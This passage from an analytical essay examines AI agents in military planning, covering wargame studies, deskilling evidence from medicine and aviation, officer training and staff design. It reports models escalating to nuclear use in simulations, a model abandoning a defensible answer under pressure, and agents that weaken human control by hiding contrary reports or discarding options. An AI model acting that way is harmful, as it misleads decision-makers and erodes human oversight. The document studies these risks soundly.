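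Those counts give every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but was more likely than the newer models to open fire on Chinese vessels. An adviser that agrees with experts on many minor points but not on whether to shoot is a poor substitute for them.

The simulated discussions were worse than the simulated choices. The imaginary players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. Discussion quality improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and may have improved further since, but a staff that asks an agent to simulate a debate between its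 sections shouldn't assume that this replaces a real debate.

Solopova and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, but compared them with students rather than experts. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. As the crises developed, then, the models' choices matched the students' little more often than chance. This doesn't show that the models chose worse, because nobody knows which choices were right.

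Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders in nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. They had eight ways to back down, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that they chose none of them in 21 games. At most they reduced the level of violence. The models also reasoned about what their opponents believed, which counts against Wilcox and Metcalf's claim about abduction, because a player has to infer such beliefs from an opponent's behaviour.

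Earlier studies had similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one in which every model escalated at first and none de-escalated during a simulated 14-day crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected their own AI players to escalate too, but were surprised when two nuclear-armed states at first avoided war. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in other games.

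An agent's effect on discussion depends partly on the model and its instructions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland. All of them became more escalatory under coercion, but Kimi K2.6 escalated most and Claude Opus 4.7 least. In an Arctic crisis game described in Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia with instructions that penalised escalation, and it never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more logical and measured than the Kremlin.

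A staff could get a hawkish recommendation from one model and a cautious one from another, or from the same model after someone rewrote its instructions, so it can't correct for an agent's advice by assuming that AI is always too aggressive. If only one recommendation reaches the meeting, the officers may mistake it for a neutral reading of the crisis.

### When an agent starts an argument

Supporters of agents can reply that agents sometimes make people argue more. The best example is the Arctic game of November 2025, in which fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries had to respond to a Russian drilling platform in Norway's waters near Svalbard. ChatGPT invented a baseless but plausible-sounding legal justification for the Russian presence, and the players had to debate how to answer it. After they took direct action, it replied with a complaint to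 the United Nations and staged video footage. Some players wanted to keep pushing, while others urged restraint for fear of losing the public argument.

Wolfe concludes that an AI adversary can reveal where allies' interests diverge. The game had no human-led Russian team for comparison, so it can't show that ChatGPT provoked better arguments than a good officer would have. Players also complained that they couldn't tell why ChatGPT made its moves.

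The contrast with the War College game is still useful, because similar software had the opposite effect in a different role. Donovan gave the team a plan that was easiest to accept, whereas ChatGPT gave the attachés a problem and they had to decide among themselves what to do about it. Awkward questions also give a team something to work out. The 101st Airborne's executive officer used a tool to produce them, and *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* cites research in which a language model playing devil's advocate helped groups rely on AI more appropriately.

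However, an agent can only ask about what its model brings up. If the same model writes the plan and asks the questions, both may have the same gap. In the exercise on the Chinese cyberattack, only a facilitator who had watched earlier classes noticed that nobody had asked the useful question, which was about Taiwan.

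## Do experienced officers lose skill when agents do the work?

Officers acquire much of their knowledge by meeting the same kind of problem many times, as the War College facilitator did. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. As agents deskill a staff, fewer of its members can catch the agents' mistakes.

No published study has measured deskilling in a military staff. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal opened only in December 2025, and to measure a loss of skill, a researcher would need to know how well officers planned before they had agents. The best measurements of deskilling come from medicine and aviation. The closest military case involves an air-defence missile and has little to do with planning.

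### What experienced officers know

In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions. He expected them to compare options, but they rarely did. An experienced commander usually recognised the fire as a familiar kind, thought of one thing to do and imagined how it would go. If he imagined it failing, he changed it or thought of something else.

An officer who works this way needs to recognise patterns, such as the signs that an enemy is covering a withdrawal. She also has to simulate a plan in her mind, so that she notices, for example, that fuel trucks going up a road will meet tanks coming down it. And she has to recognise when a report looks wrong by comparing it with what she expected. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat use Clausewitz's term *coup d'œil*, roughly "glance", for a commander's rapid grasp of a whole situation. They argue that officers develop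 it through practice and sustain it through experience.

Practice helps only when people find out how they did. In a joint 2009 paper, Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice and prompt feedback.

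Officers who review an agent's work get little practice at making estimates or recognising unusual reports. If the draft states that a march takes four hours, the officer doesn't make her own estimate, so she doesn't learn how far off it would have been. An officer also needs to have read many ordinary reports to spot an odd one, but an agent's summary leaves the ordinary ones out. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on language models, told Defense One that the models' linear style of reasoning can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive strategies that catch rare exceptions.

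Staff work without agents isn't ideal practice either. In peacetime nobody carries out most of the plans officers write, and an officer who fills in her fiftieth timetable probably learns little from it. How much skill officers can lose by handing work to an agent depends on how much skill that work maintained, which also hasn't been measured.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plant operators. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with those that were too difficult to specify. The operator also loses the routine work that kept her in practice. She usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual when she has had less recent practice.

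An officer who takes over from an agent also needs to know the current situation. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A plans officer whose agent fails during an attack does not have that time.

Bainbridge doubted that watching a machine could replace running it. People can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If designers installed a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the greatest investment in training.

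An officer's error rate can rise when an agent takes over routine work, even if her skill hasn't changed. A hypothetical supply officer makes 100 movement plans a year, 95 of them ordinary and 5 hard. She gets 2 percent of the ordinary plans and 20 percent of the hard ones wrong, or about 3 plans a year. If an agent takes over the ordinary plans, her error rate rises from about 3 percent to 20 percent because she now does only hard ones. To detect deskilling, a researcher would have to test her on equally hard plans before and after the change.

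Suppose that lack of practice then doubles her error rate on hard plans to 40 percent, so she gets 2 plans a year wrong. If the agent makes no errors in its 95 plans, the staff makes fewer mistakes than before, even though she has become much worse at her job. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the hard plans are for, and it may be a terrible one if they decide battles.

### Could AI hollow out a military?

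Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought the issue to a wide audience with an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2026. According to CSET's summary, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), she examines how the growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon works to bring more capable systems into operations and training. The use of AI in training matters because officers could otherwise use exercises to make up for practice they lose on operations.

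A staff that had lost its skill would still issue orders on time, and its weakness would appear only when the agents failed or faced a new situation. For that to happen, officers must stop doing the work themselves, lose skill as a result, and later need that skill. None of this is inevitable. The 101st Airborne's brigade, for example, kept drawing up its courses of action by hand.

The public case that skill fades relies on a few studies of civilians. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes three, which measured rather different things. In one, a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant then averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the task, while the others averaged 67 percent. The trial tested how well people learned something new, so it is more relevant to beginners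 than to experienced officers.

In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher, published a study of accountants whose software had done parts of their work for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is deskilling, though the software contained no AI and ten years is a long time to go without practice. The remaining study followed experienced doctors before and after they began to use AI.

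### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it on some days but not others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

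The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from about three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards, on days without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

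Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, their effort may have declined more than their ability, and a doctor could in principle restore that effort quickly by paying attention.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still a lower rate than before they had it. Either they had become so careless that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed, possibly their workload. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in a similar period. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,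 points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, roughly how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

The fall was also very uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from these figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the total fall. Budzyń and colleagues advise caution about results for small groups and note that unusually high scores tend to drop back anyway. The doctors also did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination.

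A Norwegian trial produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

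| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI was removed. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

This doesn't refute the Polish study. Only six experienced doctors took part, so the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those six also found no more polyps with the software on than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some had an aversion to it. Doctors who never relied on the software would have lost little when it was removed. And if the Polish doctors were missing mainly very small adenomas, a count that starts at 5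 millimetres would not show that.

The Polish study also tested doctors while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study tested its doctors after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That is plausible, but their trial could easily have missed a brief dip. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 examinations each after the AI was removed, so one who did badly in the first 20 and then recovered would barely have changed the average result. Twenty weak examinations might not worry a hospital, but a brigade that loses its network in the middle of a battle may have to make its most important decisions before its officers are back in practice.

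To identify a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people before they started using AI, on days without it, immediately after it was removed, and again some months later. Nobody has yet tested the same people at all four points.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a longer Japanese study, with three years of data on 53 endoscopists. When they worked without AI, those with high detection rates continued to improve and those with low rates showed no significant change. This is only partly reassuring, because people normally get better over three years, and the low scorers may have missed out on progress they would otherwise have made.

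A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises another possibility, that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could also explain this. If the software did distract the doctors, they had not lost skill and would perform normally in a test without it. An agent that flags every minor inconsistency in an order could distract a military staff in the same way.

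In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' diagnoses. The Polish study was the only one he included on skill after exposure to AI. He concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, presents the Polish and Norwegian results together and describes the research as inconsistent.

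### Pilots who stop flying by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

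The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

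The study can't show whether the pilots lost skill, or how much, because they weren't tested before they had automation. But it suggests that different skills fade at different rates, and a planning staff mostly uses the kind that gave the pilots trouble. A major who keeps track of five battalions in her head is doing something more like navigating without a map than holding an aircraft level. The result on mind-wandering is more hopeful. It suggests that people who stay mentally involved may keep more of their skill even when the machine does the work, though it could also mean that better navigators find it easier to stay involved.

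### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire automatically while a crew supervises. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

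John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot during its development, studied the accidents for the Army and later wrote about them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). According to Hawley, the Army knew from tests that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but did not do enough to correct this or prepare crews for it. Training consisted largely of drills for expected situations, and crews learned to trust the system without question. The Army had treated automation as a reason to demand less of the crew, but Hawley argued that supervising an automated weapon demands more, because the operator has to understand both the air battle and the errors the system can make in classifying aircraft.

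The Patriot case supports Bainbridge's argument about supervision, but it isn't a case of deskilling. Many of the operators were young and had never done the job without automation, so they had no earlier skill to lose. Experts might have fired too. The Tornado's identification signal had apparently failed, and the Patriot crew believed that a missile was heading straight for them. An experienced operator might have noticed that the "missile" was flying like an aircraft returning to base, but would have had very little time.

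A planning staff usually has more than a minute to decide, which gives it a better chance of catching an error. But the Patriot crews learned within minutes that they had hit a friendly aircraft, whereas a staff that accepts an agent's poor plan may never find out that a better one was available.

### Which skills can officers afford to lose?

Optimists expect officers to lose some skills but gain others. Weist and Kepley, who ran the Staff College's mission-analysis experiment, hope that officers with less routine work will become better at judgement. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, told Defense One that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way" and must remain able to criticise what it gives them.

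There is some evidence that work shifts in this direction. *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a Just Security article by a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, cites a study of office workers who used generative AI. Their effort moved from gathering information and solving problems to verifying the AI's answers, fitting them into their work and steering the software. The study relied on workers' own descriptions, so it shows where they think their effort goes, not how well they check. The researchers also warn that people who hand over low-stakes thinking may be out of practice when the stakes are high, which is also Bainbridge's point.

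Officers may well get better at framing problems. A supply officer who no longer calculates march times by hand can use the time to ask whether the brigade needs that road. Agents can also give officers more practice at some skills. At the Staff College, wargamers with AI played several times as many turns as teams without it.

Checking is harder to separate from the old skills. The section chiefs of the 101st caught wrong travel times and inverted phase lines because they knew how long such journeys take and what a correct overlay looks like. General knowledge of AI may not substitute for this expertise. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. If officers stop planning and only check, they will at first rely on expertise they built by planning.

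An army can let many other skills lapse. The former Pentagon official in Just Security wants to protect critical thinking but also wants the government to identify what people can safely stop doing. A staff could reasonably keep the skills an officer would need to notice an agent's mistake or to keep the headquarters working without the agent. Putting an annex into the prescribed format meets neither criterion, since a badly formatted order can still be a good one, but estimating how long a column takes to cross a river meets both.

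How often staffs will have to work without their agents depends partly on how reliable their networks are. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or nonexistent. An agent running on a computer inside the headquarters would avoid some of that problem, but its users would still have to notice its mistakes.

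The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars once satellites made it seem unnecessary, but brought the subject back in 2015 amid concern about cyberattacks on navigation systems. The Academy could draw on textbooks and on people who still knew the method. An army would find it harder to restore the judgement of planners who had spent ten years correcting agents' drafts, because officers write down very little about how they recognise a flawed plan.

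## How will junior officers learn judgement?

Deskilling happens to officers who once had a skill. A lieutenant who joins a staff that already uses agents may never acquire it.

Officers learn to judge plans largely by writing them. A captain on a brigade staff keeps a running estimate, an assessment of what her section's latest information means for the commander's next decision. She also drafts parts of orders, which a major returns with many corrections. This work is difficult. *The Machine Staff*, an article in War on the Rocks, reports an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present raw data instead of a usable conclusion.

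The same article proposes using AI first for the running estimate, the task on which captains practise. When agents saved hours in mission analysis at the Staff College, they removed work that gave students practice when they did it by hand.

Juniors also learn by asking their seniors. Some engineers Anthropic asked about their work said they now take questions to its model Claude before asking a colleague. One said that junior people "don't come to me with questions as often". A captain who asks an agent instead of a major how long a river crossing takes gets a quick answer, but she doesn't hear the major's story about a crossing that went wrong.

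### From captain to colonel

US Army officers typically become captains after about four years' service, majors after ten, lieutenant colonels after 16 and colonels after 22. The table follows an officer who becomes a captain in 2026 and joins a staff that uses AI agents for its routine drafting.

| Year | Rank | Her main work on plans | Seniors who learned without agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Captain | Corrects agents' estimates and orders | Everyone above her |
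| 2032 | Major | Checks the work of captains and agents | Lieutenant colonels and above |
| 2038 | Lieutenant colonel | Runs a staff section or commands a battalion | Colonels and generals |
| 2044 | Colonel | Commands a brigade or runs a large staff | Generals only |

For the first six years nothing seems wrong, because majors who learned the old way review her drafts and catch what she and the agent miss. The trouble starts when she replaces them. *CAC Commander emphasizes influence of a field grade officer at CGSOC graduation* (Hauck, 2026) describes the Staff College's 951 new graduates as moving from direct to organisational leadership. After that move, an officer spends more of her time judging other people's work.

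An army that discovered the problem in 2038 would struggle to hire skilled planners, since few people outside armies know how to plan for a brigade. A captain who started learning to plan by hand that year would become a lieutenant colonel in about 2050.

These dates are based on the assumption that staffs hand over the drafting at once, but the 101st Airborne's brigade handed over only part of it. They are also based on the assumption that officers learn little from correcting an agent's work, which may be too pessimistic.

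### What programmers learned

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's trial with 52 programmers, in which those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz and those without one scored 67 percent. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited people who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs using the library. Half had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write both programs correctly if asked. Everyone then answered 14 quiz questions without AI.

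The paper reports a gap between the groups of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percent rather than 17, and Anthropic's published chart shows about 65 percent for the unaided group. Either way, the gap is large, at about three-quarters of the typical spread of scores, and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be due to chance, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program.

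The gap was widest on questions about why code fails. Diagnosing those failures is the skill most like checking an agent's plan. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned it from their own mistakes. That group made more mistakes and had to fix them without help.

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls the group mostly junior. The unaided group scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced people can evidently also learn less with AI help when the subject is new to them. Officers move into unfamiliar jobs throughout their careers, and the Marine Corps students in Chapa and Cantu's exercises used their model most in those jobs.

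Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people with the assistant and sorted them by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
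| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Calculated from the table, the average score was 69 percent for the 12 people in the last three groups, about the same as for people without AI, and 33 percent for the other 12. The better methods took hardly any longer. But the 86 percent comes from only two people. Everyone also chose their own method, so more curious or able people may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

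The trial may understate the problem for military staffs. Several participants spent minutes working out what to ask the AI, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that this taught them something. The researchers expect people to learn even less with agents, which they don't have to question as much, but haven't tested this. The quiz also came straight after the task, so nobody knows what either group remembered a month later.

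Studies in other fields suggest the same. Shen and Tamkin cite one in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but only while they had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask for simulated AI help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. People also asked more often when help cost them less, and an agent on every desk makes help almost free. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) lists a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, whose title refers to harm to learning from generative AI "without guardrails", so the tool's design may matter as well as the student's habits.

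None of this proves that AI is damaging learning on a large scale, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) acknowledges. Controlled experiments are small, and organisations' usage figures show people applying skills rather than acquiring them. The Pentagon can count the users of GenAI.mil, for example, but that count would not measure whether the lieutenants among them can write an estimate.

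### Lacey and his critics

US military schools disagree about how much students should do without AI. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, told them in *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (2025) that resistance was futile. By November he had gone further, proposing in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that AI systems teach the basics for two hours a day and let students advance when they pass a test. Wargames, military history and planning exercises would fill the rest of the day. After about four hours of instruction, one of his students had built a chain of agents that followed the news, proposed changes to national strategy and collected comments on them from simulated cabinet members.

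In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Matthew Woessner (2025), a dean at the National Defense University, wants students to show first that they can read, write, research and reason without AI. He would also include AI-free checks throughout the year. He used to make statistics students work out regressions with a simple calculator before he let them use software. When he taught at the Army War College, students readily questioned their classmates but showed "a strange type of deference" to AI.

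Lacey replies that professional military education "is not grade school". War college students are about 40, they can already read and write, and nearly all of them have spent their careers without AI. This is a good argument about the students of 2025, but it doesn't cover captains. It will also stop being true of war colleges, because the captain in the table will reach one in about 2040, after 14 years of working with agents.

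Lacey and Woessner disagree less than their tone suggests. Lacey writes that critical thinking requires a large body of knowledge to test assumptions against. Woessner thinks he and Lacey can use AI well only because they bring decades of knowledge to it. They differ mainly on whether students already have enough knowledge.

Neither has strong evidence. Lacey quotes students who say that AI deepens their thinking, but he had no comparison group. Such reports have some value, since the programmers with an assistant also said they had learned less than the others did. He also cites a Harvard study in which, by his account, physics students with an AI tutor took half the time and retained twice as much. But a tutor is meant to help the student understand, whereas a staff agent is meant to get the estimate written. Lacey's model for military schools, the Alpha School in Texas, is also a grade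 school.

Woessner describes a long argument with ChatGPT about whether one side must obey the Geneva Conventions even if the other side murders millions. ChatGPT kept answering that it must, and he pressed until the answer changed. He presents this as an expert correcting a machine, but he concedes that some legal scholars agree with the model's first answer. His persistence may therefore have led the model to drop a defensible answer, and a student watching would have trouble telling that from a correction.

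Both of them underrate cheating, according to *Change or Just Cheating?* (Devine and Graham, 2026), written by an Army instructor and a recent graduate. Devine and Graham report that officers use AI to write essays and even theses against the rules, and that some admit to spending more time fooling AI detectors than composing their own thoughts. This evidence is anecdotal, but the programming trial supports it. In one early pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about 25 percent did so despite explicit warnings.

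Devine and Graham want officers to practise both with and without AI. They prefer tests such as a mock briefing to a senior leader on events that are still unfolding. Oral exams are harder to cheat in than essays, and Woessner has seen students fail them, but one of Lacey's students used AI to predict the questions in his exam.

Some evidence suggests that AI-free tests can separate people who learn with AI from people who let it practise for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper attributes this to the real skill needed to qualify for such contests, which filters out people who let AI practise for them. These findings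 don't show that a test would make anyone learn more.

*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) forecasts that AI will control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, once it can match people at every mental task, and that countries which keep humans in or on the loop will lose. Lacey still wants officers to understand war as deeply as humanly possible, and so doesn't treat better AI as a reason to let that skill decline.

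### What the schools require

Lacey's own university has largely adopted his position. Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a policy signed in June 2026, permits AI by default. A teacher who wants an assignment done without AI must explain in writing which intellectual or warfighting skill the restriction builds, and the policy treats such restrictions as exceptional. Teachers may also ban AI from exams. Students may use AI to refine their work, but not to replace their own "foundational analysis, critical thought, or expression".

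That last rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because the finished work may look the same whether or not anyone follows it. In the programming trial, people who had the assistant write all the code worked in nearly the same way as people who did that and then asked questions about the code, but they scored far lower on the quiz.

West Point requires all first-year cadets, starting with the Class of 2029, to take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI, according to its *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The West Point Association of Graduates' *Spring Newsletter 2026* reports that about 1,200 cadets take the course each year. In a later compulsory course, cadets use generative AI on projects. In other coursework, professors decide whether cadets may use generative AI, and cadets must cite any use, according to West Point's library guidance.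 An academy task force is working out what graduates should know about AI.

The Army's Command and General Staff College requires less. The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* describes the college's course on the fundamentals of AI, which is an elective. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that the 32 students in the college's AI wargame got two hours of basic instruction. That official article praises the learning but doesn't measure it. Under the published rules at these three schools, individual teachers decide whether a student ever has to write an estimate or an order unaided.

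### Smaller staffs, fewer places to learn

School takes up only a few years of a career, and officers do most of their learning in staff jobs. Several reformers want fewer of those jobs. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and an Army reserve officer, makes the case in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*. He argues that headquarters are organised much as they were in Napoleon's time but have grown larger. Armies have added people for every new field, such as air and space, and each addition gives everybody else more coordination to do. Command posts are now slow and easy to find, and Russia has lost many of them in Ukraine to artillery, missiles and drones. Agents could take over the routine work and let a much smaller team run several planning groups at once.

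Jensen's team compared designs for such a staff in three scenarios of a Chinese campaign against Taiwan: a blockade, missile strikes and an invasion. Jensen writes that an "Adaptive Staff Model", in which officers and agents keep revising a set of options instead of finishing a plan, beat the alternatives in every scenario, but his article gives no scores. The Pentagon's AI office funded the underlying report, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which Jensen wrote with Matthew Strohmeyer, who works for Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge.

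*The Machine Staff* proposes more selective cuts. It would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it. The cuts would fall more heavily on the people who produce analysis than on those with the expertise to challenge it.

But these are often the same people at different stages of their careers. Suppose a headquarters has 20 captains in two-year posts, so that ten finish each year with practice in writing estimates. If it cuts those posts to eight, only four finish each year, and some of them will leave the Army. For a decade or more, the headquarters can still fill its senior posts with excellent officers trained under the old system. After that, it has far fewer candidates to choose from. Jensen also wrote in War on the Rocks that military schools should become "smaller but more elite".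 Devine and Graham object that this would train a select few and leave the rest of the force unprepared.

The cuts may never come. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that people who expect machines to replace workers overlook the new work that machines create. Cars replaced horses, but they also needed roads, garages and filling stations. As armed forces have come to depend more on information systems, their coordination problems have grown. Lindsay quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel on President Reagan's missile-defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas observed that military software became reliable only after people had repaired it in the field, and that the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter.

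This could happen in a headquarters. If 12 officers must keep their work consistent with one another's, there are 66 pairs to check (12 × 11 ÷ 2). With eight officers, there are 28. If each of the eight also runs an agent whose output must agree with everyone else's, there are 16 parties and 120 pairs. Real staffs don't need to check every pair, and agents can do some of the checking themselves, so 120 is an upper limit.

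If Lindsay is right, junior posts will survive but the work in them will change. Whether those posts still teach judgement depends on the new work. A captain who writes an agent's instructions for assessing risk has to think hard about what a risk assessment should contain, but she learns much less about tactics by repairing a data feed.

Smaller headquarters need less equipment, give off fewer radio signals and can move faster, but they have fewer spare staff. Suppose a headquarters has five sections and each officer has a 10 percent chance of being out of action on a given day. With one qualified planner per section, the chance that at least one section has no planner available is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). With two per section, it is about 5 percent (1 − 0.99⁵). Even if being harder to find halved the risk to each officer, the smaller staff would still have a section without a planner on about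 23 percent of days.

This calculation assumes that losses are independent, which is reasonable for illness or a broken radio link. But a missile that hits a command post kills both planners, and a spare planner then helps only if she is at another site. This is a stronger argument for spreading officers out than for having fewer of them. A staff split between two sites would keep its reserve and its junior posts, but the sites would have to communicate, and their transmissions would help the enemy find the sites.

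*The Machine Staff* proposes that the Pentagon choose one headquarters to test smaller staff designs. A trial of a year or two could show whether a smaller staff plans well and survives, but not whether junior officers can learn judgement in one, because every officer in the trial would have learned the job in a larger staff.

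## Do officers still decide when agents frame the options?

If an agent has already chosen what an officer sees, in which order and with which answer filled in, she may approve a plan without really deciding anything, even if her judgement is excellent. Armed forces usually respond to this worry by pointing to the person who gives final approval. But witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official notice of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting tools.

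### What makes a decision an officer's own

An officer needs four things for a decision to be her own, and an agent can weaken each of them even when she still gives the final approval.

| Condition | What the officer needs | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | To know what the recommendation depends on and what would make it wrong | It leaves out a report that contradicts the recommendation |
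| Time | To check a doubtful point and change her mind | It produces recommendations faster than she can check them |
| A real alternative | Another option with enough detail to choose, which may be to wait | It discards options before she sees them |
| Freedom to refuse | To say no at no greater cost than saying yes | Its screen accepts approval with one click but demands a written reason for refusal |

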